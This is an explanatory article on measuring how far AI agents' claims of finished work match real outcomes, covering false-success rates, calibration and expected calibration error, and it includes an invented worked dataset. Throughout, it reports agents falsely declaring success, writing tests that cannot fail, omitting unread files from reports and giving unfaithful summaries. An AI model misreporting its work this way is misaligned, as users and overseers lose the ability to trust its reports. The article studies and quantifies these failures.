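# Measuring how well AI agents' claims of success match what they achieved

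## What an agent claims about its work, and what the claim is checked against

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a job on its own, reading files, running commands and looking at the results until it decides to stop. It usually ends by telling the user that the job is done. Some agents also estimate the probability that their work is right. Researchers compare these claims with what the agents achieved, using a handful of statistical measures. Some of these measures are much older than AI agents, such as the Brier score, which dates from 1950.

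*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to fix a bug in an authentication service with a small patch adding a missing method. A reviewing agent on the same model called the patch "a correct and complete fix" and gave it a 92% chance of success. Another reviewer, told to look for faults, still gave it 85%. The patch failed the tests, which none of these agents had seen.

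### Tasks, attempts and outcomes

A *task* is a piece of work that someone gives to an agent, such as one bug report or one request for a refund. An *attempt* is one complete run of an agent at a task. An agent can attempt the same task several times and get different results. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 tasks, each a chain of 20 programming requests, and ran every agent eight times on every chain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of the chains on an average attempt, but it completed 83.9% of them in at least one of its eight attempts.

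The *outcome* of an attempt is 1 if a check that doesn't rely on what the agent says finds that the attempt succeeded, and 0 if it failed. The *base rate* is the share of attempts in an evaluation set that succeed. For Opus 5.5 on these chains, it is 0.667, not 0.839.

An agent's claim that its code works is usually checked with hidden tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with the right answer. The agent never gets to read these tests. A customer-service agent's claim that it issued a refund can be checked against the company's database.

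An agent's own tests can't substitute for a separate grader. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prints the log of an agent asked to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. The agent assumed that the address comes before the date, and it wrote all its test lines in that order. The pattern passed all 39 tests, and the agent reported "All tests pass". The grader failed the pattern because it missed dates that come before the address.

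An agent that misunderstands its task will tend to write tests that share the misunderstanding, even if it works carefully. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces one attempt in which the agent showed none of the usual signs of sloppiness, such as repeated actions or untested fixes. The agent had concluded that the existing code handled every e-mail field of a certain kind, when it handled only the first two. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a worse problem, in which an agent's statement that it has verified its fix is "a claim, not an observation". The paper's small audit of nine attempts that ended with such a statement found scripts that printed a success message without running any relevant test, and tests that could not fail.

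An agent's own passing tests can be weak evidence that its work is correct. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build up software features in stages. The agent's last tests passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Cuadron and Gupta's agents failed far less often, but their own tests were similarly weak evidence. Hidden tests rejected 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing run of the agent's own tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

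Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, rebuilt the state of the computer at the point where an agent first had a complete solution, and ran the official grader on that state. When the agent's own checks had found no errors, the solution was correct 51.52% of the time.

An agent can wrongly report success based on an accurate observation if it checks at the wrong moment. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a stress test in which an outside process broke a database again about once per second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported the fault as resolved, each time after a trial write succeeded before the next breakage. The outcome check ran independently of these reports and failed all 11.

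So the check has to come from outside the agent. It also has to test what the agent was supposed to achieve, and the choice of test can greatly change the base rate of success. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) took 212 real software changes that had passed human review but were later found to contain a defect, and gave the original tasks to eleven models. On average, the models passed the original tests in 60.7% of cases, but passed both those tests and the tests for the later defect in only 14.8%.

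Both counts cover the same work and the same claims, but one takes "done" to mean "meets the written request" and the other takes it to mean "contains no defect that the developers would later have to repair". The first reading seems fairer to an agent that had only the written request to go on, while the second is closer to what a user wants to know. Either is defensible, but a base rate of false claims means little unless it is reported with the check used to measure it.

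Checks are also sometimes wrong. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a manual audit of 50 bug fixes that had failed a hidden test found that three were valid repairs. Every measure of an agent's claims compares them with outcomes determined by a check, so the check's errors affect the measure.

### The forms a claim takes

A *success claim* is an agent's statement, in words or in a status field, that it completed the task. If the attempt failed, the claim is a *false success claim*.

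Agents most often make claims about their work in a closing sentence, which someone then has to interpret. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) sorted the last messages of 1,730 failed customer-service attempts with two lists of phrases, one for assertions ("successfully", "all set") and one for admissions ("I cannot", "transferred to a human"). People who read a sample of 200 messages that matched only one list agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. But about a fifth of all the messages matched both lists or neither, and it isn't obvious how to count them.

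When an agent records its claim in a status field, nobody has to interpret it. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps that Advani also studied, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database when it finishes. Two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data wrote "success" every time they finished, whether or not they had completed the task, so Advani excluded them because their claims were uninformative. He also excluded 3,120 attempts in which the agent stopped without writing a status.

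Closing reports can also be missing. Of 45 failed attempts in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), ten ended without a final report, and the other 35 ended with one in which the agent said it had verified every requirement. An evaluator has to decide whether to count a missing report as an admission of failure, a claim of success or neither, and the decision changes the denominator of any rate calculated from the reports. Cuadron and Gupta avoid the problem by giving the agent a submit button and treating its use as the claim.

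A *stated probability* is the number from 0 to 1 that an agent gives as the chance that it has succeeded or will succeed. It is more informative than a bare "done", which doesn't show whether the agent was nearly certain or only hopeful. Anyone can turn stated probabilities into success claims by picking a threshold.

An agent's stated probability is only useful if the question it answers is precise. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a task can be done at all from whether a given agent succeeds at it. In their example, an agent is asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed, which no agent could do. A weak agent can also fail at a task that is feasible. So if an agent answers 0.9 to "is this possible?" and then fails, that is not evidence of overconfidence.

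Chen and colleagues also collect the agent's stated beliefs in a separate session from its behaviour, because its judgement and actions can differ. In one baseline run on 64 blocked tasks, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 but met the full standard in only 26. The standard required it to stop of its own accord, for the right reason and without inventing a result.

### When to ask, and whom

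An evaluator can ask an agent for its probability of success before, during or after the work, as Kaddour and colleagues did on 100 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A user might consult the estimate made before the work when deciding whether to hand over the task. A falling estimate during the work could be a reason to stop early and call a person. An estimate made after the work can help the user decide whether to accept the result or check it by hand.

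An agent's estimate of its own success can vary a lot depending on when it is asked. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that assessed their own progress while acting in an environment. Before starting, they generally predicted that they would complete nearly everything. Their forecasts of the final result became lower and more accurate as they worked, but even at the end they overestimated how much they had completed. Reports of overconfidence should therefore state when each agent was asked. Otherwise, two agents may look different only because one had seen more before it was asked.

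Either the agent that made an attempt or a second copy of the same model can judge whether the attempt succeeded. An agent judging its own attempt has the whole history of the work, including its reasons for thinking each step was right. A second copy reviewing the result in a fresh session has the task and the finished work, but may not have that history. Kaddour and colleagues used second copies throughout, so their figures describe how well a model reviews or predicts the work of an agent like itself, which is close to self-assessment but not quite the same.

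Zhang and colleagues give some reason to think the distinction matters in practice. They tried various ways of making agents check their work on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Having the agent check its own work before finishing raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the design. Adding a separate critic raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points. In another attempt at the date-pattern task, the critic tried a line with the date first, and the agent then repaired its pattern. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a fresh look, because the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, whichever model had done the work.

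### Calibration, discrimination and the overconfidence gap

*Calibration* is how closely each probability of success an agent states matches how often it succeeds when it states that probability. If an agent is calibrated, about 70% of the attempts on which it states 0.7 succeed. *Discrimination* is the degree to which the agent states higher probabilities for attempts that succeed than for attempts that fail.

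An agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks and states a 0.30 probability of success on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't discriminate between successes and failures. If it instead stated 0.99 on every success and 0.98 on every failure, its estimates would discriminate perfectly but be badly miscalibrated. They would also be more useful, since anyone who knew the pattern could read 0.98 as "failed".

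The *overconfidence gap* is the mean stated probability of success minus the base rate. It is positive when the agent overstates its success rate and negative when the agent understates it. An agent with a gap of zero can still be poorly calibrated, because probabilities that are too high on some attempts can cancel out those that are too low on others.

### An invented set of 100 attempts

The following data are invented, with round numbers to make the calculations easy to check by hand. A coding agent makes 100 attempts. After each one, it states the probability that the attempt succeeded. It writes "done" if that probability is 0.6 or more, and otherwise reports failure. Hidden tests then determine whether the attempt succeeded.

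| Stated probability | Attempts | Succeeded | Failed | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 24 | 36 | "done" |
| 0.6 | 20 | 4 | 16 | "done" |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 18 | reports failure |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 | "done" on 80, failure on 20 |

The base rate is 30/100 = 0.30. The mean stated probability is

(60 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2) / 100 = (54 + 12 + 4) / 100 = 0.70.

The overconfidence gap is therefore 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. This is large but plausible. One of the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested had a gap of 0.38, with a mean estimate of 0.73 after the work and a base rate of 0.35.

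## How often agents claim success on attempts that failed

A success claim is right or wrong regardless of the probability the agent had in mind. In the invented set, the agent wrote "done" on 80 attempts, of which 28 succeeded (24 + 4) and 52 failed (36 + 16). It reported failure on the other 20, 2 of which had succeeded.

| | Succeeded | Failed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote "done" | 28 | 52 | 80 |
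| Agent reported failure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| All | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 52 are false success claims, and the 2 successes that the agent reported as failures are *underclaims*. An underclaim usually does less damage, since a user who rechecks good work loses only some time. But an overly cautious agent will produce many underclaims, so they matter when comparing agents.

### Three ways to count the same 52 claims

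Evaluators divide the number of false success claims by different totals, and any of the results may go by the name "false-success rate".

| Divide the 52 false claims by | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| the 70 failed attempts | 74% | how often the agent claims success when it has failed |
| the 80 success claims | 65% | how often "done" is wrong |
| all 100 attempts | 52% | how often a user receives failed work marked "done" |

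A developer who wants an agent to admit failure more often would look at the 74% figure. A user whose agent has just reported success needs the 65% figure. The 52% figure is more useful to someone who gives an agent hundreds of tasks and wants to know how many bad results will go unnoticed.

The shares of claims and of attempts both depend heavily on the base rate. Suppose the agent still claims success on 52/70 of its failures and 28/30 of its successes, but now works on easier tasks and completes 90% of them. In 1,000 attempts, it would fail 100 times and claim success on about 74 of those failures. It would also claim success on 840 of its 900 successes. Only 74 / (74 + 840), or 8%, of its claims would be false, although it would be no more candid about its failures than before. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *f* the share of failures on which the agent claims success and *t* the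 share of successes on which it does so, then

share of success claims that are false = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*)

These rates can differ widely, as they do in Advani's data from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents built on eight model families made 9,876 attempts, of which 1,730 failed, and 616 of the failures ended with a clear claim of success. That is 36% of failures but only 6% of attempts. Advani classified the closing messages of failed attempts only, so his data give a lower limit for the share of success claims that were false. That share would be 7% if all 8,146 successful attempts also ended with a success claim, and higher if some didn't.

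### Agents that never claim success, or always do

An agent can score zero on all three rates by never claiming success, but its user would then have to check everything, even the work that succeeded. A report of false-claim rates should therefore also give the share of successful attempts on which the agent claims success. In the invented set, this is 28/30, or 93%. An agent that always claims success would score 100% on this measure, but it would also claim success on every failed attempt.

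An agent's claims of success are informative only if it makes them more often when it has succeeded than when it has failed. The invented agent claims success on 93% of its successes and 74% of its failures, a small difference. A user who knew only the base rate would give any attempt a 30% chance of success. A claim of success should raise that chance to only 35% (28/80). A report of failure is better evidence, because it lowers the chance to 10% (2/20).

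Advani excluded two AppWorld agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, which makes them real examples of the always-claiming agent. His headline figure for AppWorld, 1,425 false claims in 1,879 failures with a recorded status (75.8%), therefore covers only designs that sometimes admit failure. For the excluded designs, the rate among failures that reached a status report would be 100%. The AppWorld data also comes from models that are old by 2026 standards, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

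*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) unintentionally produced a close match to the never-claiming agent. The study tested nine combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each combination tried 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking objects or passing them from hand to hand, three times each. The agent could end an attempt by calling a function with a short report and a success claim of true or false, and a hidden program checked the physical result. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim on 70 of its 75 attempts, and in 69 of those it had hit a limit on tool calls or time. It therefore made at most five false success claims (7% of its attempts), but this low rate is almost no evidence of how well it can judge its own work.

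Lyu and colleagues give a full count of claims against outcomes for three of the combinations, and all of the rates can be calculated from these counts. Codex CLI is OpenAI's program for running its models as agents, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and Lyu and colleagues wrote the reference software.

| Agent | Success claims on successful attempts | False claims among failures | False claims among success claims | False claims among all attempts |
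|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 54/55 (98%) | 3/20 (15%) | 3/57 (5%) | 3/75 (4%) |
| Claude Opus 5, reference software | 36/37 (97%) | 13/38 (34%) | 13/49 (27%) | 13/75 (17%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30/34 (88%) | 11/41 (27%) | 11/41 (27%) | 11/75 (15%) |

Astra claimed success on all but one of its successful attempts, so its low rates of false claims don't come from rarely claiming success. Opus 5 with the reference software had a false-claim rate about 2.3 times Astra's among failed attempts, but 4.3 times Astra's among all attempts, because it also failed more often. Astra failed only 20 times, so one more false claim would have raised its rate among failures by five percentage points.

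Underclaims were very rare in these three combinations, with one for Astra, one for Opus 5 with Claude Code and none for Opus 5 with the reference software. But some agents fail to report good work because they keep acting after finishing it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, gave 20 models 1,000 household tasks in a simulator and scored separately whether the agent reached the required state and whether it then correctly reported it. Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each reached the required state in about 40% of episodes. Doubao then reported it correctly 92% of the time, but InternVL did so only 44% of the time, often because it carried on acting until it ran out of steps. InternVL would therefore score less than half as high as Doubao on a benchmark that counts only correct reports, and about the same on one that counts only results.

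### Missing, ambiguous and silent endings

In the robot experiments, when Opus 5 failed and made a claim about the result, it falsely claimed success 48% of the time both in Claude Code (11 of 23) and in the reference software (13 of 27). Its rate of false claims among all failures was lower in Claude Code (27%, compared with 34%) because it ran out of budget more often before it could say anything. In Claude Code, 18 of its 41 failures ended without any claim, compared with 11 of 38 in the reference software.

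Whether to count failed attempts with no report depends on the purpose. If the worry is that users will accept bad work, these attempts belong in the denominator, because a failure does little harm when nobody has told the user that the work is finished. If the aim is to measure how well an agent judges its own work, they are missing data. Lyu and colleagues report missing claims in a separate row, so readers can do either calculation. The choice could matter a lot in AppWorld, where Advani set aside 3,120 attempts without a status. If 1,000 of those were failures by the two designs he kept, counting them would cut the false-claim rate from 75.8% to 49.5%.

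Ambiguous wording causes a similar problem. Of the 1,730 failed attempts in tau2-bench, 361 ended with a message that matched both of Advani's phrase lists or neither. For example, a message that confirms a refund and then hands the customer to a human agent would match both. His rate of 36% counts none of the 361 as false claims. Counting them all would raise the rate to 56%, and leaving them out would raise it to 45%. Even the clear cases involve some judgement, since the list of phrases that mark an honest failure includes "shall I proceed?", which doesn't admit failure.

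An agent can also mislead without making any false statement, by leaving out what it didn't do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. They asked twelve models to review collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files would have fitted into each model's working memory at once. They then searched the log of every run to see which files the agent had opened, and gave credit for a whole file if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file entirely in 774 of 1,140 runs.

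A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the final reports from these 774 incomplete reviews, using a list of the files each agent had and hadn't read. By its count, agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 reports (53%), didn't mention that the review was incomplete in 213 (28%), and admitted it in 152 (20%). So 53% of incomplete reviews ended with a misleading report, or 80% if silence counts as misleading.

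Whether silence counts as misleading also changes how the models rank. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in 10% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok said nothing about the gap in another 66%, while Opus 5 was never silent about it. Counting silence raises Grok's rate to 76% and leaves Opus 5's at 59%. Smyth and colleagues treat both kinds of report as misleading. That seems fair here, because their prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, but it would be harder to justify for a task that didn't ask for this. Either way, explicit and silent cases should appear separately, because readers can't work out the two rates from a combined one.

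### Claims about the work and claims about its result

OverclaimBench compares an agent's report with what the agent did, not with whether the attempt succeeded. An agent might skip half the files and still find every problem. To test how the two are related, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario. False claims tended to accompany worse work. Runs that made an explicit false claim of completeness missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that had read something from every file.

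However, the runs in which the agent admitted that its review was incomplete missed the most defects, 77%. If success meant finding the defects, these agents would rank last, but they would also have made few false success claims, because they had told the user not to rely on them. A false-claim rate therefore has to be read together with a success rate.

An agent can also complete a task but report the result incorrectly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four new to-do files as planned but reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The correct total was 10. A check of the outcome alone would pass this attempt and miss the error in the report.

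Yang and colleagues studied coding agents' reports from real conversations with developers. They sampled 500 sessions at random, took at most one report from each and kept the 435 reports within the study's scope. They compared the claims in each report with the agent's earlier actions and tool results. They counted a claim as unfaithful if this record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

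The 37% is a share of all reports, including those on successful work, so it isn't comparable with Advani's 76%, which is a share of failures. It also depends on how much agents write, because each extra claim is another chance to get something wrong. The reports averaged nearly six checkable claims. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for their automated detector imply that only about a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful.

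To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the success of the task. For example, agents declared a job complete when a required part was missing, promised behaviour in conditions the code didn't handle, or took an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the user's pull request was unchanged. The rest of the 339 were mostly misread measurements, evidence credited to the wrong file or version, and faulty technical explanations.

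The 69% probably overstates how common this category is among all unfaithful claims. The collection includes only claims that someone challenged, and users are much more likely to notice that a feature doesn't work than that an explanation of a working feature is wrong.

### Why the rate differs between tasks

Among AppWorld failures with a recorded status, Advani found that agents claimed success less often when the task was harder. They did so on 88% of failures at the easiest level, 76% at the middle level and 70% at the hardest.

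But these are shares of failures, and agents usually fail less often on easy tasks. If an agent failed 20% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, then at Advani's rates it would falsely claim success on 18% of easy attempts and 56% of hard ones. A user could therefore see more false claims on hard tasks, even though the agent admitted a larger share of its failures there.

The rate may be higher on easy tasks partly because agents stop too soon. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, agents that made false claims made more calls than those that admitted failure, 51 against 34, so stopping early can't explain every false claim. The rate also varied by app, with false claims following 94.5% of failures on Spotify tasks and 65% on Amazon tasks. Advani suggests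 that failure is harder to overlook when the agent has to place an order than when it mostly reads information.

The differences in tau2-bench were even larger. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed attempts at airline tasks and 47% at retail tasks, but only 3% at telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether a fix has worked, so the customer may catch a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis. It is plausible, but only one set of tasks works this way, and it contains just 15 false claims.

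The share of failed attempts that agents claimed as successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. In the failures that Advani read, Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoned that the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had.

A change that improves an agent's work can also raise the rate of misleading reports among its failures. Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 reviews in which they either required six models to share the work with subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) or prohibited it. Sharing the work led to more complete reviews and fewer explicit false claims overall. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, the Claude models gave misleading reports more often than when working alone. An evaluator who looked only at those reviews would conclude that subagents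 had made the models' reporting worse.

### Using a language model to find false claims

Checking outcomes takes a lot of work, so developers often use another language model to read the record of an attempt and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench, with several kinds of instructions, and measured their performance by AUROC. Here, AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64 when the record left out the agent's closing message. Giving it the full specification of the task's requirements didn't help.

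The judges did much worse than chance when Advani compared false successes with failures the agent had admitted. Their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they rated the admitted failure as more suspicious in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs. An agent could therefore get better scores from such a judge by hiding its failures. An evaluator who used the judge's verdicts as outcomes would miss many false claims, so the measured rate of such claims would be too low.

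Advani got better results from simple classifiers that learn which words and phrases tend to accompany false claims. When one classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of attempts, it caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the attempts it flagged were false alarms. Its accuracy also fell sharply when he trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so it needs examples with known outcomes from the same kind of task. It can help someone decide which attempts to inspect, but it can't replace the outcome check.

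A newer model with better instructions may do much better as a judge. The detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when they just asked it to look for unfaithful claims in the report. Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were considerably older and had a harder question to answer. Yang and colleagues asked whether the agent's own records supported what it wrote, which a judge can settle by reading them carefully. Advani's judges had to decide things like whether a customer's refund went through, which may depend on facts that never appear in the conversation.

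### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a technical report published with the models in 2026, includes a test of "code summary honesty". Mythos 5 has restricted access, and Fable 5 is the generally available version with additional safeguards. In the test, Anthropic gives a model the record of a coding session that went wrong, for example with failing tests or missing features, as if the model had done the work itself. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes while praising the work. Anthropic counts the summary as dishonest if the model doesn't mention the failures unprompted, even if it says nothing false.

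Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that the rate of dishonest summaries was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 51.9% for Opus 4.6, 6.0% for Mythos 5, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. The exact percentages are Digital Applied's, but they fit Anthropic's written account. Anthropic writes that earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than 50% of the time, and that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other versions Anthropic tested.

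Anthropic chose sessions from earlier training runs in which the original model had misled the user, because it expected them to lead other models to do the same. The rates of 65.2% and 4.6% therefore don't estimate how often these models mislead users in ordinary work. Every session contains failures, so the rate is a share of failures, and a model that reported problems with every piece of work would score a perfect zero. The models were also summarising sessions they hadn't produced, which were shorter than comparable ones from real use. Anthropic nevertheless believes that the differences between models will carry over to real use. The drop is too large to dismiss, but the test would be more convincing if it included some sessions in which the work had gone well.

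The OverclaimBench results suggest that this improvement may not extend to every kind of task. Fable 5 left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete, and its reports on 40 of those (75%) were misleading. The most likely reason for the contrast is that a failing test appears in the record and the model only has to mention it, whereas an agent that skipped files has to notice, at the end of a long job, something it didn't do. Smyth and colleagues also designed their scenarios to make thorough reviews difficult, so their figure isn't typical of everyday use.

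OpenAI has published less that bears directly on false success claims. Smyth and colleagues note that its system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover several kinds of behaviour, and the overview doesn't give a separate figure for false claims, so this result doesn't show whether Astra wrongly reports success less often.

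OpenAI has also tried to train its models not to make false claims. After its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting they couldn't do them. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested were released after that change. They still claimed that 48% of their incomplete reviews were complete, and didn't mention what was missing in another 45%.

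## Expected calibration error

An agent that states a 0.9 probability of success and then fails may still have judged its chances correctly, because about one in ten such attempts should fail. To check the estimate, an evaluator has to collect many attempts on which the agent stated about 0.9 and count how many succeeded.

### The reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots the results of such counts. The horizontal axis is the stated probability, and the vertical axis is the share of attempts that succeeded. The evaluator groups attempts with similar stated probabilities into *bins* and draws one point or bar for each bin. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

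The invented agent stated only three different probabilities, so each can have its own bin. Its points are (0.9, 0.40), (0.6, 0.20) and (0.2, 0.10), all below the diagonal. They still rise from left to right, so a higher stated probability goes with a better chance of success.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, trace the diagram to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. Diagrams for AI agents tend to look like the invented one. Kaddour and colleagues drew them for three coding models, and all the curves lay well below the diagonal. When Gemini 3 Pro gave estimates near 100%, only about 20% of the attempts succeeded. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern for three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. It concludes that the confidence estimates can help rank attempts but should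 not be read as probabilities without *recalibration*, which corrects them using a mapping fitted on past outcomes.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that a standard diagram doesn't show how many attempts each point represents. In the invented set, the point for 0.9 represents 60 attempts and each of the others represents 20. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point horizontally at its bin's mean stated probability, not at the bin's centre. If the 60 attempts at 0.9 fell into a bin running from 0.8 to 0.9, a point at the centre, 0.85, would make the agent look five percentage points less overconfident than it was.

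### The formula

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, the evaluator takes the distance between the mean stated probability and the share of attempts that succeeded, then averages these distances, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all attempts:

ECE = sum over all bins of (*n* / *N*) × |*c* − *s*|

Here *n* is the number of attempts in the bin, *N* is the number in the whole set, *c* is the bin's mean stated probability, and *s* is the fraction of its attempts that succeeded.

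| Stated probability | Share of attempts | Success frequency | Distance | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The invented agent's ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.40. Three quarters of it comes from the attempts at 0.9 confidence. The largest distance in any bin, here 0.50, is the *maximum calibration error*. This measure is useful when an agent has to be reliable at every level of confidence, but Lane warns that it depends heavily on where the bin edges are, especially in small test sets.

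### When ECE and the overconfidence gap differ

The invented agent's overconfidence gap is also 0.40. The two figures are equal because the agent was overconfident in every bin, so ignoring the sign of each error makes no difference.

Suppose instead that 10 of the 20 attempts at 0.2 had succeeded. The agent would then be underconfident in that bin by 0.30, which contributes 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. ECE would rise to 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.44. The overconfidence gap would fall to 0.70 − 0.38 = 0.32, because the underconfident bin would offset part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

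In general, if the overconfident bins contribute *O* to ECE and the underconfident bins contribute *U*, then

ECE = *O* + *U*

overconfidence gap = *O* − *U*

*U* is therefore half the difference between the two figures. In the altered example, that is (0.44 − 0.32) / 2 = 0.06.

This is helpful with the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected while agents were still working. They asked for a probability of success when the coding agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Claude Opus 4.5, whose base rate was 0.27, became steadily less confident:

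| Steps completed | Mean estimate | Overconfidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.58 | +0.31 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.37 | +0.10 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.17 | −0.10 | 0.21 |

At the 25% point, the overconfidence gap accounts for all of the ECE. Underconfident bins account for about a quarter of ECE at the 50% point and about three quarters at the 75% point, so the gap presumably passed through zero between those two measurements. An evaluator who looked only at the gap then would have found nothing wrong, although ECE was probably still around 0.2.

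### A low ECE can come from an uninformative agent

An agent can have a low ECE even if its claims don't distinguish its successes from its failures. The agent from the first section states 0.30 on every attempt. On the invented set, all 100 of its attempts fall into one bin and 30 succeed, so its ECE is exactly zero. A manager could use the agent's number to predict how many of the next 100 similar attempts will need redoing, but not which ones.

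The agent that states 0.99 on every success and 0.98 on every failure separates successes from failures perfectly. With ten equal-width bins, however, its ECE on the invented set would be about 0.68, far worse than the original agent's 0.40.

An agent can therefore greatly improve its ECE just by learning roughly how often it succeeds. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 by training an agent on its own outcomes, and much of that drop comes from learning the success rate. A learned success rate also goes out of date when the tasks change. If the agent that always states 0.30 moved to tasks on which it succeeded 90% of the time, its ECE would rise from zero to 0.60.

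### How the choice of bins changes the figure

A low ECE can also hide large errors that fall into the same bin. Suppose another agent reviews the same 100 attempts. It gives 50 of them a 0.21 probability of success, and 25 of those succeeded. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.39, and only 5 of those succeeded. The attempts this agent rates higher are much less likely to have succeeded.

If the evaluator divides the scale into five equal bins, both probabilities fall in the bin from 0.2 to 0.4. The mean stated probability and the success frequency in that bin are both 0.30, so ECE is zero. With ten equal bins, the two groups fall into separate bins. The reviewer is underconfident by 0.29 in one and overconfident by 0.29 in the other, so ECE is 0.29. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warn that this kind of cancellation makes it hard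 to tell whether a lower ECE reflects a real improvement.

Splitting a bin in two can raise ECE but never lower it. The invented agent's ECE stays at 0.40 even if all 100 attempts go into a single bin, because it has no errors in opposite directions that could cancel out.

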